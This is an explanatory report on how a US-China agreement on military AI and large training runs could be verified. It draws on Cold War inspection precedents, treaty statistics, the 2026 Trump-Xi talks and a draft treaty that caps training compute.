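Rules on weapons are the hardest to check because the answer is often in software that the owner can change. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look exactly like one that does not. Harack and colleagues consider four ways in which a state might show that it was keeping such a rule:

1. It could show that the AI has no connection to the firing mechanism. An inspector would have to study the design, and the army could still have a computer elsewhere send the order to fire.
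2. It could show that the weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate on its own.
3. It could prove that an approved model is the one installed. The owner might replace the model as soon as the inspector left, unless new hardware prevented it.
4. It could keep sealed logs of how its forces used the weapon and let someone check them later, perhaps years after the fighting.

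They think the first two are technically possible but doubt that governments would tolerate them, because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to devise a defense against it. The third depends on hardware that nobody is known to have built. The fourth needs little new technology, but human reviewers would learn about the army's operations, people and equipment. It would be hard to replace them with software, because someone has to judge whether an officer who approved 50 strikes in ten minutes considered each one.

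Governments currently rely on much weaker checks. Most apply their own interpretation of the rules to their own weapons, and outsiders see very little of how they do it. Battlefield wreckage or whistleblowers might sometimes reveal whether a weapon broke the rules, but neither is dependable.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centers than about weapons. They estimate a crash program could make a small number of important data centers checkable in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These are forecasts about systems nobody has built, and they assume governments want the systems to succeed. Harack and colleagues had in mind schemes that would protect even military secrets, so their estimates are more relevant here but also more ambitious.

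### Measuring what inspectors find out

Much of the disagreement over access rests on expert opinion, some of which could be replaced with measurements from mock inspections. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to get around the checks. Such an exercise could measure how many of these attempts inspectors catch and how much secret information they learn by accident.

The organizers of such a test would need a working data center whose owner had written down the answers to some private questions, such as how much computing power it had and who its main users were. Inspectors would visit under managed access, without knowing whether the owner was hiding a forbidden training run. They would then estimate the probability of a hidden run and answer the private questions. A second group would answer the same questions using only satellite images and public documents.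 If the inspectors gave the right answer to a question a probability of 50% and the second group gave it 25%, the visit would have revealed log₂(0.5/0.25), or one bit.

Repeating the exercise with one change at a time, such as covering the racks or shortening the visit, would show how much each restriction protected the host and how much it helped a cheater. The British and Norwegian exercises could not show this, because they changed several things at once. The organizers should also keep the visitors' notes and let newer AI systems analyze them a few years later.

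A similar trial could show whether it is worth giving inspectors a model's weights and code. One team would have full access to a model and another would have only its test results, and both would predict its behavior in situations they had not seen. If full access did not improve the predictions, a treaty could exclude the weights from inspection. If it improved them a great deal, the host would have to decide whether to let someone examine the model to gain its rival's confidence.

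## Whose inspectors rival states have accepted

Mock inspections can measure how much a visitor learns, but not whether a rival government would believe her report. Even a thorough inspection is useless if that government thinks the inspector is lying or under orders. Governments have had to decide whose inspectors to trust in every treaty that sends inspectors abroad, and pairs of rivals have usually trusted only their own.

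### What the treaty counts show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution, either one the treaty created or an existing one such as the IAEA, 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties.

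These must be percentages of mechanisms, because no group of 33 or fewer treaties can produce a rate of 4.9% (one in 20 is 5.0% and one in 21 is 4.8%). A treaty with several kinds of inspection therefore counts several times. The numbers fit exactly if 61 of the 99 mechanisms came from two-party treaties, three of them with institutional inspectors, and 38 came from larger treaties, 18 of them with institutional inspectors. Washington and Moscow signed the best-known two-party treaties, so the 95% may largely reflect the practice of those two governments.

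The figures also leave out failed negotiations, including any that failed because neither side would admit the other's inspectors. They don't record whether anyone believed the findings. States may also have chosen inspectors more for convenience than trust, since inspecting each other is easy for two states but not for nearly 200. Still, the count does show that a treaty between Washington and Beijing that relied only on neutral inspectors would be unusual.

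Two-party treaties also protected spying from a distance. They contain all ten clauses in the data that forbid interfering with national technical means and all seven that forbid hiding things from them. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a new international organization for AI that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a visit, so no government would have to make an accusation. They want automatic visits because states have historically not requested special inspections of suspected violators protected by a great power. In a treaty between the United States and China, any suspected violator would itself be a great power.

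### Three inspections a year or seven

The longest argument over foreign inspectors took place in the nuclear test-ban talks that began in 1958. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States and Britain wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union saw these visits as cover for espionage.

The two sides first argued over who would be in charge. The Western governments wanted a single neutral administrator. In March 1961 the Soviet delegation demanded a council of three, with one member from each bloc and one neutral, that had to act unanimously. That spring the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. The Western governments refused because a Soviet member could have blocked every inspection of the Soviet Union.

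In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He believed American officials had hinted they would accept that number. Kennedy replied that there had been a misunderstanding. Washington had once wanted about 20 and had come down to seven by early 1963, but it would go no lower. Khrushchev complained that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three, and the Americans had then asked for more.

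A hypothetical example supports Daley's view that both figures were political judgments. Suppose that seismographs recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Three visits a year would have had a 20% chance of catching at least one test that year, and seven would have had a 42% chance. Over three years, the chances would have risen to 49% and 80%. A seismologist could calculate these chances but could not tell Kennedy which would satisfy the Senate, or tell Khrushchev how many American visitors his generals would tolerate. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

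### The Americans at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for thirteen years, starting in 1988. The Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviet inspectors lived outside a Hercules company plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which looked much like it, so the United States wanted to check what left the factory.

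Nobody gave these inspectors a clearance. Each government sent the other a list of names and could object to any name on the list it received. Accepted inspectors had immunity much like a diplomat's. The Americans had no right to enter the factory, but they watched its gates, measured vehicles large enough to hold a missile, and could have up to eight missile canisters a year opened. They could travel up to 50 kilometers from the site if their escorts agreed.

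The arrangement worked because the inspectors could check compliance at the gate without learning how the factory built missiles. The US government trusted the reports because Americans wrote them. There were still disputes. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans examine them with a new X-ray machine, and the two governments had to negotiate how to use it.

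The United States also resisted some foreign inspections. In early 1987, American negotiators demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators agreed but wanted the same right in the United States. American officials worried about Soviet inspectors entering their intelligence facilities and private weapons factories, and dropped the demand that August. The Senate then approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Senators were willing to rely on American inspectors and would probably want them in an AI treaty too.

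A similar gate could work for chips but not for models, which can be sent out of a building over a cable. An American team could live outside a Chinese chip factory and count the crates leaving it without seeing how the chips are made. A Chinese team would have a harder time monitoring American chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so posting Chinese officials there would raise a problem that the inspections in Utah did not.

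Inspectors at a gate also learn nothing about other sites. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a different missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so Washington relied on its own intelligence and took years to convince all its allies. It left the treaty in 2019. A state may have no doubt about what its own inspectors or spies found, but other countries have less reason to believe it.

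### What China has accepted

China has admitted international inspectors far more readily than American ones. It has hosted several hundred OPCW inspections since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Most were at ordinary chemical plants, but inspectors have also visited sites where China used to make chemical weapons and sites where Japan's army abandoned them during the Second World War. These visits show that China does not object in principle to foreigners checking compliance with a security treaty on its soil. They are weaker evidence about AI, because China says it has given up chemical weapons but does not intend to give up military AI.

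In the 1996 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, China resisted letting other countries use evidence from their spies to demand an inspection. It also insisted that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organization's council approve each inspection, which was more than the United States wanted. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

In one case, a search of Chinese cargo satisfied both Washington and Beijing. In July 1993, American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks at sea, it docked in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi and Chinese officials searched it while American experts advised the Saudis. They found none of the chemicals. Washington accepted the result but refused to apologize, and Chinese commentators still bring up the incident as a humiliation. The neutral search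 settled the facts in a few days, but it examined containers on a merchant ship with no PLA secrets on board.

The PLA has accepted foreign inspectors near China's borders. In 1997 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan signed an agreement that limits their forces within 100 kilometers of China's borders with the other four and provides for inspections by the parties. Each state could already see roughly what the others had at the border. China has been far more guarded about its nuclear weapons. It has fewer than the United States or Russia and relies partly on secrecy to protect them. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

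Under a 2004 understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries, American officials visit some Chinese companies, accompanied by Chinese officials, to check how they are using American goods. This is probably the closest precedent for an American counting chips in a Chinese data center. But these companies want the goods, and Washington can cut off their supplies if they refuse a visit. The PLA has no such reason to admit inspectors.

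Chinese officials have said much more in public about controlling military AI than about who would check it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper, which warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and undermine trust between states. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry official promoted "human-centered" military AI. China and the United States then declined to join the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

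### What the United States has accepted

The United States has let more foreign officials into military sites than China has. Soviet and later Russian inspectors visited US missile bases for decades under several treaties. OPCW inspectors worked at US Army depots while the Army destroyed its chemical weapons, a job it finished in July 2023. As with the INF missiles, the inspectors were watching weapons the United States had already decided to give up.

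A 1998 law lets the president refuse any chemical weapons inspection in the United States that may threaten national security, although the Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception. Congress also barred inspection samples taken in the United States from being sent to laboratories abroad. If Iran had been able to impose that rule at Parchin, the IAEA's laboratories would never have received the dust that contradicted Iran's account. American negotiators would have trouble asking China to accept more intrusive inspections than Congress has accepted.

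President Donald Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that the United States opposed global AI regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position would not necessarily rule out a deal with China alone, and Trump has been talking to Beijing about AI since May.

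### The 2026 talks

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check this. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first round took place that September, while Trump was publicly rejecting new limits on AI.

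Xi then visited Washington. At the end of the three-day summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and that the White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese government's announcement, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but says "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless, but inspectors would need the two governments to agree on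 what their words meant.

Even less is public about the incident channel. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. Lonergan points out that they are not arms control because they include no verification or enforcement.

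According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks for Washington, said before the November meeting that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would at least let each government's testers see how the other's testers work.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that a human must be involved before any "major military operation". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

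The account published by China's state news agency doesn't make clear which version Xi accepted. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement about military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 28 neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The leaders have therefore begun with the kind of rule that is hardest to inspect.

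That week, Washington was tightening its controls on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What experts outside government have proposed

Unofficial talks have run for longer, with the Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, holding a dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, covers what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. In Venice in 2024, a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for independent research on how to verify AI safety commitments.

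Several American proposals start with nuclear weapons. An essay in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi extend the 2024 pledge on human control to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to verify it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wanted to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts who could deal with the details. Nuclear weapons are a sensible place to begin politically, because neither leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, but a poor place to begin inspections. Nuclear command systems are among the most closely guarded equipment either country has, and an inspector who learned enough to confirm that a human was in control might also learn how to disrupt that control.

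The South China Morning Post reported that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, conceded that a worldwide convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. But he thought countries broadly agreed on some principles, including human control over the use of force.

Talks can also raise the suspicions they are supposed to calm. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials defended the AI dialogue in July 2026 partly because it would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could cite that argument as a reason to refuse inspectors.

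Chinese experts have a longer list of reasons for distrust. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an account of how Beijing sees the rivalry, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao cites America's stated aim of winning the AI race, its export controls and its blacklisting of Chinese companies, all "in the name of safeguarding national security". Beijing could see an American offer to count Chinese chips as another such measure. An inspector who noted serial numbers might discover which chips had reached China in breach of American law, and through whom.

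### A treaty in which each power keeps its own inspectors

The most detailed plan so far would let the United States and China go on doing their own checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt work toward such systems, possibly for decades. The two countries would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states, and a shared technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

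The treaty would also support each power's independent efforts to verify compliance. Intelligence agencies would help find existing chips, using supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. Each government could then compare the shared body's findings with its own. Two-party Cold War treaties protected national technical means for the same reason.

The draft would regulate training in three bands, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

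| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach 10²² operations and break the monitoring rule in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ operations of a banned run.

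Limits this low would require much more access than a cap of 10²⁶ operations. A military site with 100,000 such chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so it would have to account for more than 99.9% of its computing time over a year to rule one out. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the hardware. If some of those inspectors came from the rival power, its government would readily believe their findings, but the host country's armed forces would find it very hard to let them in.

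While the Executive Council has only two members, either could block a finding against itself, as each pair on Korea's neutral commission could. The draft's support for independent checks would limit the damage, since the United States could leave or retaliate based on its own evidence without waiting for a vote. Other countries would then have to decide whether to believe the American accusation or the Chinese denial.

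Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They offer a staged version that would build up to the full treaty. Daley's proposal of advance warning about large training runs is much more modest. Both countries would keep building more powerful AI, and the records they shared would mainly reduce the chance of a surprise.

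### What could change either side's mind

Even Daley's modest exchange depends on what each government expects from the race. He argues that both might want it if neither thought a small lead would last, and if a rival's panicked attempt to catch up would hurt them more than hiding a project would help. A government that expected a permanent lead would have no reason to give warnings that could weaken it, though the country that expected to lose would welcome them.

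Washington is currently harder to persuade than Beijing. American officials believe they are ahead, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. They might become more open to a shared limit if they saw evidence that Chinese models were catching up despite the chip controls, but that evidence could also make them race harder. A serious AI accident could change both governments' positions. Khrushchev offered inspections soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and the two superpowers set up their first hotline the following June. But the crisis did not lead to an agreement on inspections, so an AI accident might bring only better warnings.

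China would need to know that inspectors were not collecting targets or enforcing American export law. A treaty could bar both governments from using inspection records for trade penalties, and could let inspectors confirm a chip's type without reporting its serial number to their own officials. Beijing might still suspect that the records would reach American intelligence. It would have more reason to take the risk if its own engineers received the same access in Nevada and if Washington offered something it wanted, such as easier access to chips.

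American senators would want evidence that Chinese testers report unfavorable results. To start gathering it without opening any secret program, the two governments could each run the same dangerous-capability tests on a public Chinese model such as Qwen, seal their results and exchange them on the same day. If the Chinese team reported a dangerous ability that the Americans had also found, its next report would be easier to believe. If the results differed, engineers could debate the test without exposing secrets.
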